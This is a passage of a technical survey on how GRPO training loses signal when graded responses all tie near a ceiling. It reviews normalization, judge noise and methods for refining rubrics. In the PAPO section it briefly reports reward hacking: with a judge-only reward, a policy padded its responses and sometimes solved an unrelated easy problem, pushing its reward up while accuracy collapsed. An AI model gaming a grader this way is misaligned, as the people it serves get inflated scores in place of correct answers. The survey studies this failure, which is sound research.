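*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by matching each response, as soon as the policy finishes it, against three earlier ones: the current best, median and worst. Because a response's win rate would depend on which opponents it met, the method fits Bradley-Terry scores, which account for the opponents' strength. It also adds a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, because a response that won all its comparisons would otherwise have an infinite score, just as full marks on a rubric imply infinite quality.

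Education researchers have been choosing pairs this way for longer. In comparative judgement, examiners compare two pieces of student work and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. Alastair Pollitt developed an adaptive version, which pairs pieces whose current scores are close. In theory, each decision then provides more information, because a comparison, like a criterion, is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. Pollitt reported reliabilities above 0.9, much higher than ordinary essay marking usually achieves.

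Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment later used simulations to show that adaptive pairing inflates these figures. Even when the simulated judges chose at random, the reliability could look acceptable. Suppose a judge compares four equally good responses by tossing a coin. If adaptive pairing matches the first-round winners with each other, and the losers with each other, one response always ends with two wins and another with none. If each winner meets a loser instead, all four finish with one win each a quarter of the time. Adaptive pairing therefore spreads out the scores on the basis of early luck, and a reliability formula that ignores how the pairs were chosen counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

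To check whether a tournament's ranking reflects more than chance, a developer can run the tournament twice on the same group of responses, with a new draw and new judge calls, and compare the two rankings. This check would not detect a bias that affects both runs, such as a preference for longer answers.

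## What happens to training when a whole group gets the top mark

A tournament always gives GRPO a ranking to learn from. Most training still scores each response separately, and once the policy is good enough, every response in a group can get the same top score. Written as a formula, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

with $\bar r$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. Such a flat group doesn't change the policy, except that a KL penalty, if the recipe has one, still pulls it back towards its starting point. The result is the same whether the responses are all perfect or all useless.

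### How often groups go flat

Flat groups are easiest to study with pass/fail rewards, such as a check of the final answer to a math problem. If the policy passes with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when the pass rate is 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The chance that all $n$ responses get the same reward, so that the group is wasted, is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For a group of eight, that is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%.

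In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of responses with zero advantage in a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on 20,000 math problems, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. The share rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% after 750 steps and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090.

These figures include groups in which every answer was wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 28% to 45% of groups were flat. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. The balance probably shifts toward all-correct groups as a model improves. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, the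 groups with little variance after training clustered where the average reward was close to 1.

He and colleagues also compared 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. The share of flat groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That share is a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show how much flat groups reduce accuracy, because smaller models tend to produce more of them and would probably end up less accurate anyway.

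### Slow learning from an accurate grader

Rewards don't have to tie exactly to slow training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that when the rewards of the policy's responses vary little, the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the reward among the starting policy's responses, averaged over prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The accuracy of the grader doesn't enter the bound. A grader can rank every pair of responses correctly and still teach very slowly if it gives nearly all of them the same reward, because the gradient that drives training is then close to zero.

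To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with seven graders, treating another reward model's scores as true quality. One grader kept the true ranking but compressed the differences. It raised true quality much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Some even beat training on the true scores in the first couple of epochs, because their rewards varied more. With longer training, however, true quality levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

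Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. Seven graders are too few for these figures to be precise, and the second correlation is negative only because the set included a grader that ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together. But that grader is a good model of a ceiling. Razin and colleagues also proved that a grader can work well for one policy and give another almost no gradient, as happens when a policy's responses become too good for its rubric to tell apart.

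The proof assumes exact gradients and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division seems like a remedy, because it rescales rewards to the same spread in all groups whose rewards aren't all equal.

### Tiny differences that count in full

Suppose $K$ of $n$ responses get one reward and the rest get a lower one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the advantages:

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{n-K}}$$

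If seven responses score 1.00 and the eighth scores 0.95, the seven get advantages of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. Seven passes and a failure would give the same advantages, because normalization cancels the size of the gap.

With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation does little harm. In a group of eight whose rewards aren't all the same, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51 (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, 2026). With fractional rewards, this factor has no such limit. In that paper, a policy recommends products, and the reward for a recommendation is the share of people who named it. A group in which one recommendation matched a single person out of 40 got the same advantages as a group in which it matched all 40. One 3-billion-parameter policy trained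 this way broke down after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. Another policy trained normally once the method also controlled the length of its lists, so the breakdown was a worst case.

The small differences near a ceiling are often the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a response meets, and a rubric has ten criteria. A perfect response then loses at least one point 9.6% of the time. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives the chance that such errors create a difference in a group of $G$ perfect responses, each marked down with probability $q$:

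$$1 - (1-q)^G - q^G$$

With $q$ = 0.096 and $G$ = 8, the result is 55%. In most of these groups, the judge marked down only one response, which gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is as good as the other seven.

The problem grows as the responses converge, because the true spread in quality shrinks while the judge's errors may not. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) measures the risk by how often a response one standard deviation from its group's average gets an advantage with the right sign. If the errors are normal and independent, and we ignore a small correction for group size, the sign is right 84% of the time when the judge's typical error equals the true spread. This drops to 63% when the error is three times the spread and 54% when it is ten times. The division keeps the advantages just as large in the last case as in the first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a matching result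 for the update itself, whose minimum noise grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance.

Random grading errors may still do less harm than the size of the advantages suggests. Each response in a group of perfect responses is equally likely to be marked down by mistake, so the errors average out over many groups. Sakib tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model that handled customer requests in a simulated office, using a grader that wrongly failed 10% of correct results. In one version of the training, the wrong failures hit single responses. In the other, they hit whole groups, so they could not create differences between correct responses. The average score over training differed between the two versions by 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033.

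The judge's errors do not cancel out when they depend on the text. If the judge often overlooks warning signs listed in the last paragraph of a medical answer, training will discourage answers that put them there, and the division will make this effect strong.

### Training without the division

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, leaves out both the division by the group's standard deviation and a correction for response length. Advantages then keep the scale of the rewards. If seven of eight responses get full marks on a ten-criterion rubric and the eighth loses one point, the eighth gets an advantage of −0.09 instead of −2.65, and the others get +0.01.

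The evidence mostly fits the arithmetic. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school math with pass/fail rewards. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about the difference that the random seed alone makes. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that removing the division had little effect on math, but it had a clear effect with a reward model, whose scores are noisy and close together. Without the division, an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on a test of general instructions rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative writing score rose from 61.1 to 68.1.

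Other fields show similar effects. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, with rewards based on its stated probabilities. The division made those probabilities too extreme, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) found that removing the division reduced overoptimization, because reward models often give similar images almost the same score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned off the division when training four policies on a mix of rubric scores, overall ratings and program checks.

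The main counterexample comes from *GDPO* (2026), which trained a small model to call software tools using two rewards, one for the right call and one for the right format. With the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without it, none did, and accuracy was slightly lower.

Dropping the division also brings back the problem that Razin and colleagues described, in which the policy learns very slowly from differences near the top that are small but real. Whether to divide therefore depends on how reliable the small differences are, which *STAR-GRPO* (2026) is designed to measure directly. It scores each response in two ways and shrinks the whole group's advantages when the paired scores are unreliable. This improved quality on medical questions graded by rubric, according to a separate judge. None of these methods helps when responses have exactly equal rewards.

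### Discarding flat groups and finding harder prompts

The best-known way of dealing with flat groups is to discard them. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, does this and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of groups whose responses earned different rewards. He et al. compared this with simpler options on a 7-billion-parameter math model. Ordinary GRPO scored 65.0% on a standard math test, discarding flat groups without replacing them scored 67.1%, and DAPO's method scored 68.3% but needed 1.8 times as much sampling. Later methods try to avoid the extra sampling by predicting a prompt's difficulty beforehand or by reusing earlier groups that had mixed results.

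Discarding groups whose responses all get the same mark limits training to groups with different marks, so prompts on which every response gets full marks drop out. If the judge is fallible, discarding can also select for groups it has misgraded. Suppose 80% of groups consist of eight perfect responses, the other 20% contain real differences, and the judge makes errors as in the example above. The filter keeps all the groups with real differences and 55% of the perfect ones, so about two thirds of the groups it keeps have different marks only because of the judge's errors.

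Harder prompts are a sounder remedy, for the same reason that above-level tests work, but only up to a point. He and colleagues found that flat groups were least common at intermediate difficulty, because problems that are too hard produce groups in which every response fails. The main obstacle is the supply of good hard problems, which *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes often require expert effort and a reliable way to check the answers.

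Using a harder prompt also leaves the responses to the original prompt tied. Training on questions about patients with kidney disease and a history of bleeding might make the policy better at medicine in general, but it provides no signal about which of the two warfarin answers to prefer. Many people will still ask the easier question, and the difference between a good answer and a better one matters to them.

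### Giving saturated groups something to learn from

Yang and colleagues asked whether prompts that the policy has already mastered can still be useful. They kept 4,300 math problems that the untrained policy had solved in all eight attempts, trained on nothing else, and changed one part of the process at a time. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks of math, reasoning and instruction following. The second column describes the new difference that each change can create:

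| Change | New difference | 1.7B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Irrelevant text added to prompts | Correct against wrong | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Rephrased prompts | Correct against wrong | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| More random sampling | Correct against wrong | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Two constructed wrong answers | Correct against wrong | 31.5 | 41.2 |
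| Reward model's score added | Among correct answers | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Judge's rating of the reasoning added | Among correct answers | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Judge's rating of originality added | Among correct answers | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards added | None between real answers | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The most effective change was to construct wrong answers. An extra instruction tells the policy to solve the problem incorrectly, and two of the resulting solutions are grouped with six correct ones. By the formula above, the correct solutions get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The gain over ordinary GRPO was about 2.5 points for both policies, and it persisted when only 40% of the training problems were saturated. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was only 0.7 points. Scores on single benchmarks often differed by ten points or more between methods, so small differences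 in the averages are weak evidence that one method is better.

The wrong solutions needed faulty reasoning as well as a wrong final answer. When Yang and colleagues kept a correct solution and changed only its final answer, the averages fell to 27.7 and 33.4, both below ordinary GRPO. Training on such a group penalizes good reasoning because the final answer is wrong.

Adding constructed wrong answers gives the group some scores below the top mark. This can make the policy more reliable on problems it almost always solves, but all six correct solutions get the same advantage, whether they are elegant or barely adequate. On the warfarin question, the plainer answer would get the same advantage as the fuller one each time it appeared. Because the plainer answer appears nine times as often, its lead could even grow.

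The imaginary rewards contain even less information. They are used only to calculate the group's average and standard deviation, and they give every correct answer the same positive advantage. Yang et al. tried different numbers of imaginary zeros with the larger policy, and every version did worse than ordinary GRPO. He et al. reported the opposite for a similar method, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.6% to 67.2%. This may be partly because their data also contained all-wrong groups, for which the method creates negative advantages. The method added 4.6 points when they applied it only to those groups, and 2.2 when they applied it only to all-correct groups. Their baseline is also weak. In the main comparison, ordinary GRPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter math model's accuracy on school problems from 86.3% to 65.3%, and their method lowered it to 69.7%.

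### Separating the correct answers

Only the extra scores in the table can rank one correct answer above another when both get the top mark. These scores gave mixed results with saturated problems. Tan and colleagues got a more consistent gain by changing how such a score enters the advantage calculation.

In the PAPO method, a program first checks the final answer, and GRPO computes the usual advantage from the result. A judge then scores the reasoning of each correct response as 0, 0.5 or 1. A second advantage compares these scores among the correct responses only, and PAPO trains on the sum of the two. In a group of eight correct responses, the first advantage is zero, but the second can still be higher for a careful proof than for a lucky guess. The share of responses with zero advantage stayed at about 44% instead of rising to 69%, and accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3%, five points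 above the peak of ordinary GRPO.

Restricting the judge to correct responses was important. When the judge's score was the only reward, the policy wrote longer and longer responses, until its reward approached the maximum and its accuracy fell to 2.4%. On problems it couldn't solve, it sometimes neatly solved an unrelated easy problem instead. Multiplying the judge's score by the pass/fail result prevented the collapse but raised peak accuracy by only 0.4 points. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the single division by the standard deviation, because in groups with both right and wrong answers, the gap between the two far outweighs any difference in reasoning.

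They also tested whether any difference among correct responses would have done as well, by replacing the judge's score in matched runs:

| Score among correct responses | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length | 47.0% | 40.5% |

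Random scores break the ties too, as the judge's scores do, but they made the policy worse than leaving the ties alone. This is the best evidence that the gain came from information about the reasoning. It also suggests that noise can do real damage when it is the only thing separating the scores of correct responses, as it would be near a ceiling.

The judge seems accurate enough for this purpose. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct solutions, and it marked down four of the 238 that the annotators considered flawless. At that rate, a false difference would appear in about 13% of groups of eight flawless solutions. PAPO also divides by the standard deviation, so each false difference would have its full effect on training.

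But the judge's scale also has a top mark, 1, and the judge gave it to 245 of the 332 correct solutions, even though the policy that wrote them had not yet been trained on these rewards. As the policy's reasoning improves, more groups will get the top mark for every response on this scale too. Tan and colleagues raised accuracy on OlympiadBench to 54.7% with a finer, five-level scale and a larger judge, but because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show which helped.

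## Writing harder criteria as responses improve

Unlike a rating scale, which has a fixed top mark, a rubric can gain new criteria. Once someone adds the missing criterion about paracetamol, the two warfarin answers no longer tie. Several research groups have automated this step, adding criteria either before or during training.

### What "harder" has to mean

A harder criterion helps only if its difficulty lies near the quality of the best responses the policy currently writes. Suppose each response meets a criterion independently with probability $p$. The criterion separates a pair of responses when one meets it and the other doesn't, which happens with probability

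$$2p(1-p)$$

A criterion that half the responses meet separates half of all pairs. At a pass rate of 90% it separates 18% of pairs, and at 99% only 2%. The formula is symmetric, so a criterion with a pass rate of 10% also separates 18% of pairs, and one with a pass rate of 1% separates 2%.

Criteria often fail to distinguish between the responses in a group. *RuACT* (2026) looked at 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to a group of eight responses, all from GRPO training of a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. In 35.7% of cases every response met the criterion, and in 25.2% none did. Only the remaining 39% could affect the advantages.

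Criteria that every response meets need a different repair from criteria that none meets. When an independent judge scored the responses from 0 to 1 on the same requirement, it found differences in quality for 71% of the criteria that every response met, but for only 29% of those that none met. A finer criterion can therefore often separate responses that all pass, but responses that all fail usually don't differ in quality yet. Sampling 64 more responses produced at least one success for only 21% of the failed criteria. Writing the criterion into the prompt, however, raised the pass rate from 1% to 91%, so the policy could meet most of these requirements but rarely did so unless the prompt stated them.

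To help the policy meet hard criteria, *RuACT* adds up to three unmet criteria to the prompt and generates a guided response. If that response outscores every ordinary one, the policy learns to imitate the token probabilities the model produces when it can see the criteria. The test used 931 criteria that the untrained policy had failed in all eight attempts. After 200 training steps, 42.9% of these criteria were met by at least one of eight unguided responses, compared with 35.0% under ordinary GRPO.

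A criterion of the right difficulty can still be useless. For example, half the answers in a group might meet "Gives the year in which warfarin was approved" without being better than the other half.

### Asking what separates two strong answers

Zhang and colleagues, who have a theorem that errors among the best responses matter most, also built a method for reducing those errors. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge uses it to score a pool of responses from models stronger than the policy. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring responses and revises the rubric to reflect the difference between them, by adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria. In the next round, the judge scores the pool with the revised rubric, and GPT-4.1 compares the new top two. GPT-4.1's instructions include a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half the criteria. A criterion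 separates the most pairs of responses when half the responses pass it.

One of the paper's examples concerns a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eye, and the initial rubric gave each of them 18 points out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it. With the refined rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The imaging criterion accounted for two of the three points between them. The third point came from a new criterion about other cranial nerves and looks doubtful, because the winning answer, as printed in the paper, names only one such nerve.

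To test the rubrics in training, they ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter base model, with GPT-4.1-mini giving the verdicts. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. In the table, "good" pairs come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from 16 leading models. The last two columns give how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (strong) and from the base model (weak):

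| Training | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 17.2 | 5.8% | – | – |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 25.8% | 30.0 | 26.0% | – | – |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
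| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubric raised the win rate in all three domains, and great pairs helped more than good ones. On health questions, the initial rubric did worse than imitating Gemini's answers, and refinement clearly beat imitation only with more than one great pair.

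GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that disagreement between two models wouldn't blur the comparison, but it means the win rates measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, which may not be the right ones. The HealthBench score, which rose from 30.0 to 35.1, is more reassuring because physicians wrote those criteria.

The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so 40.3% doesn't mean that the initial rubric ranked strong answers worse than chance. Breaking ties at random would also raise the figure. Refinement would have had to break ties in about 18% of pairs to gain the 8.9 points between the initial rubric and four great pairs this way. Random tie-breaking wouldn't explain the better policies, though. Accuracy on strong pairs doesn't fully explain them either, because the rubric that trained the best policy was not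 the most accurate on those pairs. But with about 1,000 pairs, the gap between 47.9% and 49.2% could easily be chance.

Strong answers did not help every kind of grader. When Zhang and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to pairs of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the health win rate was 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when they fitted it to the policy's own responses. They suggest that a reward model learns superficial features of the stronger model's writing, which have little effect on rubric scores.

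In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained with four diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

### Other rubrics written before training

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this refinement procedure on ordinary preference pairs, with mixed results. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o chose the right response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 67.6% with the refined one. But it reached 66.8% with a rubric that a model wrote in one pass after seeing sample responses. On 10,200 human preferences, the refined rubric was slightly worse than no rubric. These results don't refute the training results, because the tests didn't focus on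 the best responses and the procedure was included as a baseline for a competing method. But they suggest that much of the benefit comes from showing the rubric writer real answers.

The competing method, RRD, considers a criterion too easy if more than two of eight responses from strong models meet it, and splits any such criterion. It discards new criteria that are near-duplicates or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and stops after 15 rejections. Rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%. The results are stronger evidence for using great sample responses than for using diverse ones. Accuracy was 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, and using both added only about a point to Gemini's result.

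*RubricHub* (2026) applies a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts, adding harder criteria to each base rubric to separate excellent responses from exceptional ones. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which tested up to 15 rounds of revision, accuracy mostly stopped improving after the early rounds, while the number of criteria and the cost kept growing.

All of these rubrics are finished before training begins. Their difficulty depends on which responses someone chose to collect, and the policy may surpass that level or never reach it.

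### Training the rubric writer together with the policy

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, let the rubrics change with the policy. One 8-billion-parameter model writes both the responses and, with a different prompt, the rubrics. A fixed judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubrics. Training alternates between 50 steps on responses and 50 steps on rubrics. In the rubric steps, the reward is higher the further the judge, using the model's rubric, scores a current response above one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.

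This needs no human labels, but it assumes that later responses are better. If the policy has begun to exploit the criteria, the later response may be worse, and the rubric writer learns to prefer it.

The resulting policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.3% when the rubric writer finished its training first and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Most of these benchmarks have checkable answers, in subjects such as math and code. Rubrics matter most for open-ended answers, but on AlpacaEval, the one benchmark that tests them, the policy scored 42.2%, below the 45.5% it reached with GPT-4.1's rubrics.

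The study also suggests that a grader's score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a grader can pick the one good response out of four, while the trained rubrics scored 46.0%. Yet the reward model produced the worst policy, at 59.7%. Rubrics that did better on the test generally didn't train better policies either.

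### Telling a weak rubric from identical responses

A fixed schedule doesn't depend on whether the rubric still works. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, repeated the 50-step alternation and tested it on 100 prompts at five points. The share of groups with exactly equal rewards stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000, even though the rubrics did become more specific than those of an untrained writer.

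Their method, RACE, distinguishes two causes of equal rewards. Either the rubric misses real differences, or the policy has written nearly the same response eight times. RACE checks how many three-word sequences the responses share and how similar their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) are. When the rewards are nearly equal, RACE drops the group if the responses are alike. If the responses differ, it treats the rubric as the cause, keeps the group out of the policy update, and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a training pair for the rubric writer.

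RACE switches to rubric training when groups with high and nearly equal rewards make up a large enough share of recent batches, about 40% at first. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving. Over 500 policy updates, RACE made 200 rubric updates, compared with 500 under the fixed schedule.

Under RACE, 24.5% of 32,653 training groups were flat, and the share didn't rise over time. The comparison with 27% to 44% is rough because those higher figures come from 100 test prompts, but the difference at the end is too large to be sampling error. In 95.5% of the remaining flat groups, every response scored at least 0.8, while in only 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less. Scores were still concentrated near the top overall, with every response scoring at least 0.8 in three quarters of all groups.

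The policy averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for the fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version | Policy average | Rubric accuracy (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0% | 49.2% |
| Policy also trains on uninformative groups | 70.8% | 48.7% |
| Rubric writer trains on random groups | 71.4% | 47.9% |
| Flat groups filtered out, no other sorting | 70.9% | 45.1% |
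| Phases of random length | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Fixed 50-step phases | 71.3% | 44.3% |
| Thresholds fixed at their starting values | 72.1% | 47.1% |

Every part seems to help, but it is a little suspicious that almost any change brings the average back to about 71%, including shorter target phases or a lower target for the share of groups set aside. This could mean that the parts only work together, or that the 73.0% average came from favorable settings. None of the eight benchmarks tests open-ended writing.

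The larger problem is that RACE uses the old rubric's order to decide which response in a saved pair is better, then rewards new rubrics for widening the gap. If the old rubric narrowly ranked the worse response higher, training makes the error bigger. When the two scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the "better" response, so the rubric writer learns an arbitrary preference. Near-ties were only about 5% of the pairs in a sample from rubric training, but RACE has no independent way to determine which response is better.

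### Splitting a criterion that everyone meets

*RuACT* refines individual criteria within each group of eight responses. When all eight meet a criterion, a separate model proposes up to five finer ones. For "explains the bleeding risk", these might include naming the mechanism and saying which symptoms are emergencies. The model sees the prompt and the original criterion but not the responses, so it can't tailor the new criteria to one answer. The judge then applies them to the eight responses, and the method keeps up to three that only some responses meet. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the finer ones share the other half, so the topic doesn't count for more than it did before.

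Writing criteria at the right level of difficulty was hard. Of 93,523 proposed criteria, 64% received the same verdict for all eight responses, and the method kept only 21%. The share that every response already met rose from 43% to 54% during training, so the proposed criteria did not get harder as quickly as the policy improved.

The best test of the new criteria used 300 fresh groups and an independent judge of quality. It counted how many pairs got different rewards, and how often the reward order matched the judge's, with half credit for ties:

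| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching finer criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled finer criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

If ties were equally common among the pairs that the judge ranked, the original rubric put about 62% of the pairs it separated in the right order. The matching criteria separated many more pairs at the same accuracy. The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs, but their accuracy fell to 54%. Splitting therefore gave the policy more comparisons to learn from without making them more reliable.

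The effect on the trained policy was modest. Over four medical and scientific benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.5% under ordinary GRPO, 57.3% with either splitting alone or reweighting the existing criteria, and 59.1% when the method combined splitting with teaching unmet criteria. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.0% with splitting and 45.3% with reweighting. These are single training runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

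### Replacing saturated criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces saturated criteria instead of splitting them. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy that writes video scripts in groups of eight. When all eight scripts get full marks on one or more criteria, GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements. The judge rescores the same scripts with the new criteria before the policy update. The other criteria keep their scores, and each replacement has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces.

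In one case, all eight scripts got full marks for including the elements the user requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script still got full marks, but another got none because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

Some of the eight scripts received different scores on the replacement criteria in 78% of the 3,336 updates. On a test with twelve fixed measures of quality, the policy scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for a policy trained on fixed rubrics. These are averages over four training runs for each of three kinds of video. GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and scored the test, which raises the same concern as GPT-4.1's double role. But Claude Sonnet 5 and human raters also preferred the new scripts. The human raters favored them in 38 of 60 pairs and favored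 the fixed-rubric scripts in 13. This is the strongest evidence that criteria written during training can improve open-ended responses.

Replacement criteria worked best when they described a flaw to avoid. These gained 3.8 points over fixed rubrics, while replacements that described a quality to achieve gained 2.0. When Tian and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same scripts, scores on the flaw-based criteria had 19% more variance.

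They also isolated the effect of revising the rubric, but only for a milder version of the method that revises one rubric for all prompts of a kind. They took one checkpoint for each kind of video and continued training from it twice, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one, using the same data order and random state. The revised rubric was ahead by 0.1 points after five steps and 0.8 after 20. In full training, the milder version gained 1.1 points.

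Changing the criteria doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to the same task, and both did worse than fixed rubrics. One method generated new criteria from differences between responses and kept those with the widest spread of scores, but these don't always track quality best.

Eight perfect scores are also weak evidence that a criterion is no longer needed, since a criterion with a 90% pass rate produces them 43% of the time. When Tian and colleagues sampled fresh scripts for 940 of the updates, all eight scripts still had full marks on the old criteria only 56% of the time. The share of scripts that met all the old criteria rose from 87% to 90% by the end of training, so the policy hadn't become worse at meeting them. Still, it seems safer to keep the criterion for a requirement such as warning about bleeding. If every response meets it, it cancels out of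 the advantages, and if one doesn't, the reward still reflects that.

### Where the new information comes from

| Method | Source of new criteria | When they change | Main result | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 compares the two top answers from stronger models | Before training | Health win rate 34.4%, from 21.7% | A pool of strong answers for each prompt |
| Shen and colleagues | A model splits criteria that strong answers often meet | Before training | JudgeBench accuracy 73.3%, from 55.6% | Eight strong answers and repeated checks |
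| EvoLM | Rubric writer trained on later against earlier responses | Every 50 steps | 69.3%, against 68.3% with a writer trained first | One rubric update per policy update |
| RACE | Rubric writer trained on pairs that the old rubric barely separated | When high, equal rewards persist | 73.0%, against 71.3% on a fixed schedule | Two rubric updates per five policy updates |
| *RuACT* | A model splits a criterion without seeing the responses | When all eight responses pass | 57.3% from splitting alone, against 56.5% | Up to 120 verdicts per group in the first round |
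| *RARE* | GPT-5.4 compares the current responses | When all eight get full marks | 75.8, against 72.0 with fixed rubrics | 7.8% more model calls |

The results aren't comparable because the tasks, policies and tests differ. The methods differ most in how they determine which of two good responses is better. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are much stronger than the policies they help train, so they can detect differences that the policy's own rubrics miss. EvoLM and RACE don't use a stronger model, but they have to assume that later responses, or responses that previously scored slightly higher, are better. A leading laboratory may not have a model stronger than its best policy, so the successes with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 may not carry over to training that policy.

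The overhead looks manageable in all cases. The 7.8% in the last row comes from two extra calls per update, one to write the replacements and one to rescore all eight scripts. An update happens only when a criterion saturates.

### Keeping scores comparable

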